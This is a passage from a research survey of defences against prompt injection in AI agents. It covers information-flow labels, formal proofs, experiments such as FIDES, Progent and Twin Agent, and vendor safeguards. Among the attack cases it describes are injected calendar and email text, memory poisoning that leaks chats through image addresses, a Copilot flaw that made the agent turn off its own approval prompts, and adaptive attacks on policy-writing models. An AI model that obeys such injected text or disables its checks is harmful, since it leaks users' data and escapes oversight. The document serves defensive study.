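All six patterns depend on ordinary software keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. A single oversight can undo that separation. For example, if a tool fails and the controller passes its error message to the privileged model, the message may quote a line from the attacker's email. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad", partly because it makes an assistant much more complicated to build. Each new feature is another chance to let untrusted text through. Simplicity is therefore a security advantage, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues kept their patterns simple so that builders could analyse them.

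The patterns also depend on the trusted input being trustworthy. In the dual LLM pattern, the privileged model follows whatever the user enters, including an attacker's text copied from a website. Builders can also wrongly trust material that seems to belong to the system. Dongol analyses real attacks that worked through an assistant's saved memories and the descriptions of its tools. A plan written before the agent opens the calendar offers no protection if the model based it on a memory that already contained the attacker's instructions.

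An attacker may also exploit the user directly. The user reads the quarantined model's summary, which might persuade them to paste private data into a website. No limit on the agent's tools prevents this, although Willison suggests that a model could warn users about such requests.

### Are these agents too narrow?

People want agents largely because they can respond to what they find. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that fixed plans break even without an attack. In their example, an agent has to fetch last week's sales figures from a billing service, but the service has moved to a new address and the planned call fails. A useful agent would look up the new address, but one with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed call. Debugging is even harder to plan, because each test result determines what to examine next.

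A plan can include branches, such as looking up the documentation if a call fails. Xiang and colleagues reply that nobody can list every possible failure in advance, and that an attacker who controls a result may be able to choose which branch the agent takes. They also note that only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to revise its plan or its permissions. This supports Wang and colleagues' complaint that such benchmarks make restrictive safeguards look better than they are.

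Beurer-Kellner and colleagues deliberately prevent their agents from performing arbitrary tasks. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They therefore advise companies to build agents for particular applications and to combine several patterns.

Models have become much harder to fool since June 2025, but the reply still holds, because a low attack success rate does not guarantee that an attack will fail. Whether a builder needs that guarantee depends on the task, and an agent that sorts holiday photographs probably does not. For the assistant that screens job applicants, the objection is weak, because the narrow design gives up little that a recruiter needs. The objection is strongest for coding agents, which have to read unfamiliar material and act on it.

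Several researchers have looked for a compromise. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) let one agent read everything and send short hints to a second agent, the only one that can act. They observed that attacks on the strongest models tend to need long texts, so strictly limiting the length of the hints should keep most attacks out while leaving room for useful advice. This is much more flexible than a list of fixed choices, but it doesn't guarantee security, because someone may find a short attack that works.

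*Trident* (2026) keeps free text away from the planning model and measures and limits how much information that model receives from untrusted content. The planning model can send a quarantined model questions that have a fixed set of possible answers. Software counts the information each answer can carry towards a total limit, so a yes-or-no answer counts as one bit. Signals such as a failed call also count. With a limit of ten bits, an attacker can steer the agent into at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different courses of action. One of those could still be harmful, so each call must also either satisfy rules that another model writes without seeing untrusted text, or get the user's approval within limits that an administrator sets.

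The paper's main example is a request to deal with whatever a caterer's email asks for and pay the invoice. A fixed plan would block a fraudulent change of bank details in that email, but it could not complete the task, because the agent has to read the email to find out what needs doing. Under *Trident*, the email can influence which supplier the agent pays, but the account number must come from the company's own records. Those records don't contain the amount, so the rules can only cap it. A false invoice below the cap could still get through unless someone checks it.

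How far such a compromise can go depends on how much the user has specified. A request to tell Jane that the user will be 15 minutes late specifies the whole action, so the software can block everything else. A request to do whatever Jane's email says specifies only where to find the instructions. In that case, according to *Trident*, no policy can always distinguish the user's intentions from an attacker's, so the agent has to ask the user.

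## Formal proofs: tracking where data came from

A formal proof about an agent starts from exact definitions of the system, the attacker and the protection, then shows step by step that the protection holds. The argument for the design patterns is similar but informal, so a builder can more easily overlook one of its assumptions. Much of the formal work uses information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which software labels every piece of data, updates the labels whenever the system combines data, and checks them before the system acts.

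### Two labels and a rule for mixing

An integrity label records whether an attacker could have influenced a piece of data. Its simplest values are trusted and untrusted. A confidentiality label records who may see the data, and its simplest values are public and secret. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) frames the two as questions of what sources influenced the data and who may observe it. The two labels are independent. A stranger's blog post is untrusted and public, while a stranger's email to the user is untrusted and secret. *SPA* (2026) traces the labels to two older security models, Biba's for integrity and Bell and LaPadula's for confidentiality.

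Each label has an order, written ⊑, which shows where data may flow:

trusted ⊑ untrusted

public ⊑ secret

Data may move in only one direction. For example, a program may copy a public address into a secret file, but it may not copy a secret note onto a public page. Similarly, an action that requires trusted input may not use untrusted data.

When a system mixes two pieces of data, the result gets the lowest label that is at or above both. This operation is the join, written ⊔:

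trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

public ⊔ secret = secret

The two labels combine separately, and mixing data never makes either label less restrictive, so (trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret). If a confidential report quotes one sentence from a stranger's web page, the whole report becomes untrusted and stays secret.

The labels "public" and "secret" are too crude for an office, where most documents are open to only some people. A confidentiality label can instead list the people who may read a document. A text made from two documents gets the intersection of their lists, because only someone who may read both sources may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. An integrity label can likewise list everyone who could have written the data. The combined text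 then gets the union of the lists, since anyone who influenced either source may have influenced the result.

### How FIDES uses the labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) applies these labels to agents. It presents FIDES, a planner, which is the software that decides after each message whether to query the model, run a tool or answer the user.

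The system prompt and the user's request normally start as trusted and public. Each tool labels what it returns, either as a whole or field by field, so it can mark an email's timestamp as trusted and its body as untrusted. The software then labels each model response with the join of all the labels in the conversation. This is deliberately pessimistic because nobody can reliably tell which passages influenced the model.

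A policy engine, which is ordinary software, checks the labels before every tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. A tool call with consequences may run only if the call and its inputs are trusted, and a call that sends information may run only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second rule alone would not stop a prompt injection, but it would limit what the injection could disclose.

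If FIDES used only labels, reading a single untrusted email would make everything the model wrote afterwards untrusted, and the engine would block most of its actions. FIDES therefore hides some results from the model by storing them in variables, as in the dual LLM pattern. It hides a result only if showing it would make the conversation's label more restrictive, so the model can still read everything else.

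The model can pass a variable, without reading it, to a tool or to a second model that has no tools and whose answer goes into a new variable. FIDES also lets the model read a variable, but the conversation then takes on the label of the variable's contents.

The second model's answer can have a fixed form, such as yes or no, or a choice from a list. The software that generates the answer prevents the model from producing anything else. FIDES records the form in the label and orders the forms by how much information they can carry: yes-or-no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no, which carries at most one bit, while refusing untrusted free text.

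### The schedule, label by label

Suppose the user again asks the calendar assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. The calendar has one entry by the user and one by a stranger, and the company lets the boss read both. The email policy requires that the call and the recipient's address be trusted and that every recipient be allowed to read the body. The body may contain untrusted text. Costa and colleagues mention that FIDES can enforce this kind of rule because it labels each tool input separately.

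| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The user's own entry | Trusted | User, boss |
| The stranger's entry | Untrusted | User, boss, stranger |
| The finished schedule | Untrusted | User, boss |
| The call to the email tool | Trusted | Anyone |

The model first calls the calendar tool. Both entries have more restrictive labels than the conversation, so FIDES puts them in variables and the conversation stays trusted. The model then passes the two variables to the tool-less model, which turns them into a schedule. The schedule is untrusted because one of the entries was, and only the user and the boss may read it because they are the only people on both entries' reader lists.

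Finally, the model generates a call to email that variable to the boss. Its context contains only the user's request and the names of variables, so the call and the address are trusted. The boss is also permitted to read the schedule, so the policy engine allows the call.

Now suppose the model opens the stranger's entry, which tells it to send the schedule to the stranger. The conversation becomes untrusted. If the model obeys, the engine refuses the call because it is untrusted, and would refuse it anyway because the stranger is not permitted to read the schedule. Under this policy, the engine would also refuse the honest email to the boss, because that call comes from a conversation containing the stranger's text.

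Other policies can be stricter or looser. The basic rule for actions with consequences requires every input to be trusted, so it would refuse even the first email because its body is untrusted. The email policy that Costa and colleagues tested lets the assistant send a message from an untrusted conversation if the recipients are allowed to read it and it contains no untrusted link. Under that policy, the assistant could still email the boss after opening the stranger's entry, but an injection could also make it send the boss an email.

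### What the labels guarantee

The confidentiality guarantee for FIDES is explicit secrecy. Let *g* be the combined effect on stored data of the sequence of actions an agent performed. Explicit secrecy requires that if any two sets of stored data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, agree on everything public, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) do too, even if *d*₁ and *d*₂ contain different secrets. An attacker watching the public data would therefore have seen no difference if the agent had performed the same actions with different secrets.

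Costa and colleagues state that their labelled loop can enforce this property, but their paper includes a proof only of a supporting lemma. Protection against unwanted actions follows more directly, because the engine never runs a call whose label breaks the policy. Neither guarantee depends on how hard the model is to fool. On AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every attack that its policies prohibited.

The guarantees hold only if the user's messages, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and incoming data is labelled correctly. They therefore don't cover the WhatsApp attack, in which a malicious tool changed its own description. The proofs also treat the model as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same response, and they don't account for what an attacker could learn from timing or the size of network messages.

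A stronger property, noninterference, requires that secrets have no effect on what the attacker can see, including which actions the agent takes. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for agents because it would essentially prohibit any publicly visible action after a tool call that might have read a secret.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) nevertheless proved a version of noninterference for every program in a small language they designed for agents, including programs that run code written by the model. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the result. This guarantee still lets a secret affect whether a program finishes. The language also has an operation that relabels untrusted data as trusted, because some tasks are impossible without it. Garby and colleagues proved that this operation cannot expose secrets, but it weakens the protection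 against unwanted actions. In tests of an agent written in the language, the attacker succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

CaMeL is another system in this family.

### Tasks that depend on the data

Costa and colleagues divide tasks by whether the agent's next step depends on what it has read. A task is data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain. Sending the schedule to the boss is data-independent because the assistant always reads the calendar, formats the entries and sends one email. FIDES can handle these tasks while keeping all untrusted text inside variables.

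A data-dependent task needs different calls for different data. In one of their examples, the user asks the agent to check the three newest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The agent cannot decide whether to create the event without learning something from the emails, and whoever wrote them can influence what it learns. A strict rule that only trusted data may affect the choice of action makes the task impossible.

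FIDES gets around this by restricting answers to a fixed form. The tool-less model reads the emails and answers yes or no to whether they contain a meeting request. The planner reads only that answer. If it is yes, the tool-less model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable, which the planner passes unread to the calendar tool. The policy needs an exception because the decision now depends on an untrusted answer. An attacker can cause a false yes or fill in false details, but cannot turn the task into a search of the inbox.

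The exception makes the system harder to check. Garby and colleagues object that someone reviewing a run cannot tell whether an answer that passed in this way was harmless or a leak. There is also little evidence yet of how well the method works, because the tests of FIDES did not include fixed-form answers.

How much this matters depends on the kind of work. Costa and colleagues classify 5 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10 percent of its travel tasks as data-dependent, compared with about 43 percent of its banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the engine blocks the payment the user wanted.

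### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

A useful assistant often discloses private data on purpose. An assistant that answers meeting requests, for example, has to reveal when its user is free, even to strangers. This would violate noninterference. To permit such disclosures, a builder would have to write a release policy for each task.

In November 2026, Dongol proposed judging an agent against a reference agent instead. The reference agent follows the same fixed plan, under the same monitor that permits or refuses tool calls, but its model reads untrusted text only as data and never follows instructions in it.

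Dongol defines a leak as two runs with the same attacker input but different secrets, in which the attacker sees different things. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever it has a leak between two secrets, the reference agent also has a leak between the same two secrets, possibly with a different attacker input.

Suppose an injection makes the meeting assistant send the user's calendar. The definition allows this, because the reference agent would have sent the same calendar in response to a legitimate meeting request. If the injection also makes the assistant include a password-reset code, the definition doesn't allow it, because no email makes the reference agent send the code.

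This definition can be too permissive. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a user's four-digit PIN once and learn whether the guess was right, while an injection makes the agent reveal the whole PIN. For any two PINs, some guess would distinguish them, so the agent counts as relatively secure. Dongol acknowledges this kind of gap and offers a stricter version, in which the reference agent's input must be chosen without knowing the secrets.

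#### A fence that works and an approval that fails

One safeguard that passes is a fence. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. It then silently refuses each injected call while the reference agent waits. All other steps are the same in both agents, so the attacker sees the same things from each. Dongol proved this for every plan, provided that each injection causes a single tool call and the secrets do not affect when the model obeys. The fence amounts to FIDES's rule that only a trusted conversation may act.

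If the agent raises the fence even one step after reading a stranger's email, an injection can send out private data in between. The fence also blocks the agent's own use of the withdrawn tools, so an assistant that lost its email tool on opening the calendar could not write to the boss. This is not a fault under the definition, because the reference agent loses the tool too, and even a monitor that refused everything would count as perfectly secure.

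Asking the user to approve a tool instead of an exact call fails as a safeguard. Suppose the user approves a reply, but the approval permits any next use of the email tool. An injection can use that approval to send private data before the reply goes out. The monitor then blocks the real reply because the approval has already been used.

Approving the exact text and recipient fixes this for an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages. An attacker who can also measure timing may still learn whether a secret is identical to the approved reply, because the injected copy would arrive slightly early. This risk is small for most users.

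#### What the machine checked

Dongol produced the proofs with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, verified all of them, along with verdicts on 25 small example agents. This makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, but people still have to judge whether a real product matches the definitions.

The definitions also apply only to agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text, whereas many current agents let the model choose each tool call as it goes. They exclude tools whose replies depend on the agent's request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. They cover only leaks, so an injection that deletes the user's appointments without revealing anything would not violate them.

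*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) addressed that last gap in the same month. An agent has relative integrity if the reference agent, given the same trusted inputs, could also have performed every series of actions an attacker can cause. A model of EchoLeak passes this test but fails the test for leaks, because Copilot was already placing images in its answers and the attack changed only what the image addresses contained.

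A flaw in GitHub Copilot gives the opposite result. Text in a source file could make the agent turn off its own approval prompts and then run a command. The reported command revealed no information, but the reference agent would never have run it. VS Code, the editor involved, now asks the user before the agent changes those settings.

An attack can pass both tests. Dongol describes a support desk whose model checks that a customer has given the right credential before releasing an order. An email that makes the model accept anyone passes both tests, because an honest customer would have received the same reply. Dongol therefore added a third property, which requires the same runs of the reference agent to reproduce both the leak and the actions. The fix is to have ordinary code compare the credentials and to use the model only to find the credential in the email.

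### What the proofs leave out

The guarantees for labels all hold only if the first label on each piece of data is correct. In the tests of FIDES, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company that deploys an agent has no list of attacks to check against, so it must decide for itself whether to trust a shared document or a colleague's forwarded message. One field wrongly marked as trusted lets an attacker's text into the conversation with full authority. Costa and colleagues mention that a builder might mark a document as trusted after a filter finds no injection in it, but the whole guarantee would then depend on that filter.

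Saved memories are easy to mislabel. In a 2024 attack on ChatGPT, a web page or document made the assistant store an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, that instruction made the assistant leak the user's messages through an image's address, as in EchoLeak. In Dongol's model of the attack, a fence works if the software treats loading the memory as reading untrusted text, but fails if it treats the memory as part of a clean new session.

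Information can also leak through the agent's choice of action. Dongol describes an agent that sends an outsider either a 1 or a 0, depending on the user's private notes. Both digits are public, so each message passes a check that tracks data but not decisions. Each message reveals one bit, but 14 well-chosen ones would identify a four-digit PIN. Explicit secrecy permits this kind of leak, so an attacker who can see which tools a FIDES agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the user's secrets. Noninterference prevents the leak but also blocks many ordinary tasks.

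The largest omission for most users is that a permitted message can still contain false content. The stranger can still put an invented meeting in the schedule, and the policy engine will allow the schedule to be sent. One AgentDojo attack makes a travel assistant praise a particular place. Costa and colleagues don't try to prevent this, but they point out that the text keeps its untrusted label, which an interface could show to the reader.

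False content can also cost money. In one of Dongol's examples, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice contains an instruction to make a second payment to someone called Mallory, following it violates relative integrity, because the reference agent pays only once. Following an instruction to change the payee to Mallory satisfies relative integrity, because an invoice that originally named Mallory would have had the same effect. Preventing that fraud takes a separate check against the company's own records, as in *Trident*.

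## Experiments on design-level safeguards: protection and lost usefulness

A proof can show that an agent never makes a forbidden tool call, but not how much useful work the agent can still do. Researchers have therefore built several design-level safeguards and tested them for both protection and usefulness, mostly in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. The safeguards usually reduce attack success to nearly zero. The share of tasks that the agent can no longer complete ranges from almost none to most.

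### FIDES with its checks on and off

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES, their label-tracking planner, with a basic planner that shows the model every tool result. In tests with GPT-4o and one of AgentDojo's attacks, the attack succeeded 152 times against the basic planner, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, and never with them on.

The same checks also stopped every attack on the basic planner, but FIDES is more useful because hiding untrusted text in variables lets the agent do more before the checks block it. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four workplaces.

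| Planner, with GPT-4o | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84% | 42% |
| FIDES | 61% | 50% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner, and 16 points more with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. With the checks off, the variables alone lowered task completion by 6.3 points with o1 and 23.7 with GPT-4o. The paper's summary gives only the o1 figure. A builder using GPT-4o who moved from an unprotected basic planner to FIDES with its checks would see task completion fall from 84 to 50 percent.

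Some of this loss comes from the model rather than the rules. GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls that brought untrusted text into the conversation. On the travel agency tasks, FIDES completed 41 percent with GPT-4o, compared with 73 percent for the basic planner under the same checks. With o1, FIDES completed 68 percent.

The count of zero successful attacks also depends on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's scoring program recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with FIDES's checks on, but Costa and colleagues rejected all three after inspecting them. They did not count actions that their policies permit, such as sending a Slack message that contains no link and discloses nothing confidential.

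### Counting approvals

Comparing FIDES with an agent that acts freely may be unfair to it, since many products ask the user to approve every consequential action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a Microsoft paper (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, February 2026), therefore counted approvals. An ordinary agent needed approval for each consequential call, while an agent with labels needed it only for calls that broke the policy.

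TCR@*k* is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals. With the o3-mini model and no approvals, the basic agent completed 24.3 percent of AgentDojo's tasks and FIDES completed 50.1 percent, so FIDES makes the agent more useful by this measure.

Their own planner, Prudentia, reached 59.1 percent. It adds three things to FIDES:

- The model knows the labels and policies, so it can plan around them.
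- Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why it needs the contents.
- The model can ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which then counts as trusted.

If an email contains a to-do list with ten items that each require a consequential action, endorsing the email takes one decision instead of ten approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals over all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. Prudentia completed 73.2 percent of tasks and FIDES completed 75.7 percent.

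Endorsement also makes a mistake more harmful. A user who endorses an email without noticing a hidden instruction gives that instruction the authority of a trusted source, whereas ten separate approvals would give the user ten chances to notice something odd. The experiment could not measure this risk because it had no human participants. Kolluri and colleagues instead assumed that users would approve legitimate calls and stop malicious ones.

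On WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, attacks diverted the basic agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals there. This was an easy test of utility because the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither task requires reading what strangers have written.

### Progent's rules for each tool call

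FIDES requires a builder to label data and adopt a new planner. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a checkpoint between an existing agent and its tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tool names and inputs. For the schedule task, it might let the assistant read today's calendar and send email only to the boss's address. Ordinary software compares each tool call with the rules and refuses any call that no rule allows.

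A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Since an attacker may influence those proposals, a program called an SMT solver, which decides whether logical conditions can hold, compares each new policy *P*′ with the old one *P*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

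Any change that would widen the agent's permissions needs approval, so between approvals they can only shrink, even if an attacker controls the model that writes the policies. In the AgentDojo tests, 6 percent of changes would have widened the permissions.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, with little effect on utility, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, another benchmark. Both tests imitated a careless user by automatically approving every wider policy. The guarantee about shrinking permissions therefore did not apply, and the 1.0 percent mainly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote rules while under attack. When a careful person reviewed the policies for AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

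*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hand-written policies are prone to error, that malicious tool results may loosen the rules through the update mechanism, and that Progent does not defend against attacks on the text of an answer. Requiring a person to approve updates largely addresses the second objection, provided that person is careful. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the third limitation, and they left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer a traveller towards a different hotel.

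### Outsiders test Progent

Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, including instructions aimed at the model that writes the policies, and found that attack success increased only marginally. In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues repeated this kind of test in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both the agent and the policy writer.

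| AgentDojo workplace | No safeguard | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a necessary, already authorised step to get the policy writer to permit it. On average it did worse than the fixed attack, probably because its gentler wording was also less likely to make the agent act. The low figure may therefore be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to the safeguard.

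For this reason, Narisetty and colleagues call the result one small-scale data point. They tested one safeguard on one weak model, with one handwritten attack and eight user tasks per workplace. They left out the travel agency because the small model got stuck in long loops there. The office results don't show whether Progent stops attacks, because no attack worked there even without it. They ran everything three times with similar results, so the figures are repeatable, but they may not apply to other models or attackers. Their company, LaunchSafe, did not build Progent, but it is developing security tools based on the same principle.

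In this test, protection reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 percent and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a stronger outside test the same month. Its automated attacker revises an injection six times, using only each version's success rate as feedback. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attacker succeeded in 52.4 percent of cases without a safeguard and 7.7 percent against Progent. It succeeded in 28.0 percent against PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every fixed attack on the same agent. Progent reduced utility by at most 7 points. The attacker had no information about which safeguard was in use, so someone who had studied Progent might succeed more often.

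DRIFT, a related system, limits the agent to a plan but also has a language model judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task. AutoDojo's attacks more than doubled the success rate against DRIFT on each of the three main models, for example from 2.6 to 6.4 percent on GPT-4o-mini. The rates stayed low, but the increase suggests that attackers can exploit a model wherever a design relies on its judgement.

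Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests are riskier. Without a safeguard, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5 percent of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, such as a to-do list on a web page. For more specific requests, the rates were 43 to 64 percent. Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at 11 percent or less for every kind of request, partly because they often allowed only reading when the request was vague. This restriction also blocks the to-do list actions that the user wanted.

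### Tasks that change along the way

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this difficulty. Its 60 user tasks cover shopping, software projects and daily life and average about seven steps, and the agent must change its plan during every one. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first, so a safeguard that blocks all outside instructions will fail.

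| Safeguard | GPT-4o: utility | GPT-4o: attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: utility | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

With GPT-4o, Progent cut the number of completed tasks from 32 to four. Li and colleagues found that the policy writer struggled to choose the right permissions from a larger set of tools, and its mistakes built up over long tasks until the agent could use almost no tools. This explains much of the difference from the 7-point loss that AutoDojo measured on AgentDojo's shorter tasks. Both measurements can be right, but the one that more closely resembles the agent's actual work is more useful to a builder.

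The AgentDyn figures may overstate the loss of usefulness for products whose users can step in, because Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation. The figures are less informative about protection, since the attacks were fixed and, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, weak against the latest models.

Meta-SecAlign, a model-level safeguard, kept 55 percent utility on AgentDyn with 9.0 percent attack success. This looks like a better trade-off between protection and usefulness only if attackers don't adapt to the safeguard, and Nasr and colleagues did adapt their attacks to it.

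### Two agents in OpenClaw

A simpler design has one agent read and another act. In March 2026, *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* tested this design with an email assistant on the open-source platform OpenClaw. The first agent reads the emails and can only store a summary. The second can send email but sees only that summary. A separate measure, structured messages, puts the summary into fixed fields such as sender, subject and requested actions.

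Darren Cheng and Wen-Kwang Tsao of TrendAI Lab tried 22,899 different attacks from an earlier public contest on a single agent running GPT-5-mini. Only 649 of them, or 2.83 percent, worked, and they used those to test the safeguards.

| Configuration | Successful attacks | Share of the 649 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured messages alone | 92 | 14.18% |
| Separate agents alone | 2 | 0.31% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

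Choosing only attacks that had already worked sets the starting success rate at 100 percent, so the improvements look dramatic. It also makes some improvement likely even if a safeguard does nothing, because a model may respond differently to the same text each time. Suppose 1,000 attacks each work 30 percent of the time. About 300 would work in a first run, and only about 90 of those would work again in a second run with nothing changed, which would look like a 70 percent reduction. Rerunning the 649 attacks on the unprotected agent would have shown how much of the fall was due to chance.

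The selection also leaves out the other 22,250 attacks. The paper converts its results to shares of the full set, such as 0.009 percent for separate agents, but these shares are accurate only if none of the excluded attacks would work on the new designs.

The comparison between designs is more reliable, because all of them faced the same attacks. Two attacks succeeded with separation alone and 92 with formatting alone, which is strong evidence that separation did more than formatting. None succeeded when the two were combined, but the difference between two and zero is too small to show that formatting adds anything to separation.

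With both measures in place, 63.7 percent of the summaries still contained material from the injection, so the second agent often received some of the attacker's content. The experiment did not include attacks adapted to exploit this exposure. The paper does not report how well the divided assistant did its ordinary work.

### Short hints in Twin Agent

In July 2026, Hu and colleagues tested Twin Agent, in which one agent reads everything and sends hints to a second agent, which takes the actions. They limited each hint to 100 or 200 characters and added a detector that blocks suspicious hints.

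| Test and model | Utility, unprotected | Utility, Twin Agent | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

The bug-fixing result is the most impressive, because debugging is hard to plan in advance. When Hu and colleagues prevented the two agents from communicating, the agents fixed no bugs. Some losses are not visible in the averages. For example, utility on AgentDojo's Slack tasks fell from 90.5 to 66.7 percent. Bug fixing also cost about twice as much per task.

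These attacks were static, so Hu and colleagues wrote an adaptive one for the bug-fixing agent. They used a program to search for persuasive hints, then put an instruction in the bug report for the reading agent to copy one out. The reading agent always complied in a separate check, and the complete attack succeeded in 11 of 232 tasks, or 4.7 percent. They reran those 11 tasks five times each, and none of the 55 attempts worked. They concluded that the successes were largely random, but zero successes in 55 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 5 percent.

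Twin Agent still relies on a model to resist whatever fits within the length limit, so it is partly a model-level safeguard, which helps explain its high utility.

### Comparing the systems

| System | What enforces the rule | What it protects | Utility cost | Adaptive attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Software that checks labels | Actions and private data | 84% to 50% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o | No |
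| Progent | Software that checks each call against rules a model wrote | Actions | Up to 7 points in AutoDojo, 47 on AgentDyn with GPT-4o | Yes, its makers and two outside teams |
| Separate agents in OpenClaw | The reading agent has no email tool | Sending email | Not measured | No |
| Twin Agent | A length limit, a detector and the acting model | Actions | Little on average, but about double the running cost for bug fixing | Yes, its makers only |

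The safeguards protect strongly in these experiments, but most of the figures come from fixed attack sets and from the people who built the system being tested. Not all the outside tests are independent either, since AgentDyn and AutoDojo both share authors with DRIFT, though not with Progent.

Tests with fixed attacks are less misleading for design-level safeguards than for filters, because rewording an injection may get it past a filter but cannot add an address to a list that software checks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly argues that controls outside the model can require engineering effort and reduce speed and utility, but that builders can check them against a specification instead of relying only on known attacks. This advantage is smaller where a model writes the rules or interprets the hints, and those are the parts that adaptive attackers have targeted.

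Narisetty and colleagues describe a harder test that they have not yet run, in which the attack uses only actions the policy already allows, such as emailing the boss a schedule with a fraudulent link.

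## Makers' own reports: safeguards in current products

The companies behind the best-known agents combine model-level and design-level safeguards, though in very different proportions. None of them claims to stop every prompt injection. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). Anthropic calls it "far from a solved problem" in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*.

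### OpenAI's comparison with customer service

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) compares prompt injection to social engineering, the manipulation of people through lies and pressure. According to OpenAI, early attacks could be as simple as a command added to a Wikipedia article. Newer models are less likely to obey such commands, so attackers now write messages that look like ordinary business. One such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked against ChatGPT half the time in testing.

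OpenAI says filters usually miss well-developed prompt attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and filters often lack the necessary context. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie, and the employer doesn't expect the worker to catch every lie, so its software limits the size of refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI advises builders to ask what limits they would place on a person in the agent's position, and to give the agent the same ones.

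The comparison with a human worker understates the risk that one injection may work on thousands of copies of a model, since a lie that fools one worker may not fool the next. A builder who caps each refund should therefore also cap the total.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes ChatGPT's main design-level safeguard, Safe Url, which guards against data theft through web addresses. A separate program collects addresses from the public web without access to anyone's conversations. Before ChatGPT loads an address automatically, software checks whether that exact address is in the collection. If it isn't, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user. An address that contains a user's private data will almost certainly fail this check.

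OpenAI decided against relying on a list of reputable sites because such sites can forward a request elsewhere, as the approved Teams service did in EchoLeak. Safe Url does not check whether a page's content is true. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* adds that limited leakage may still be possible, and that OpenAI's developers might forget to use the safeguard in a new product.

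### Lockdown Mode

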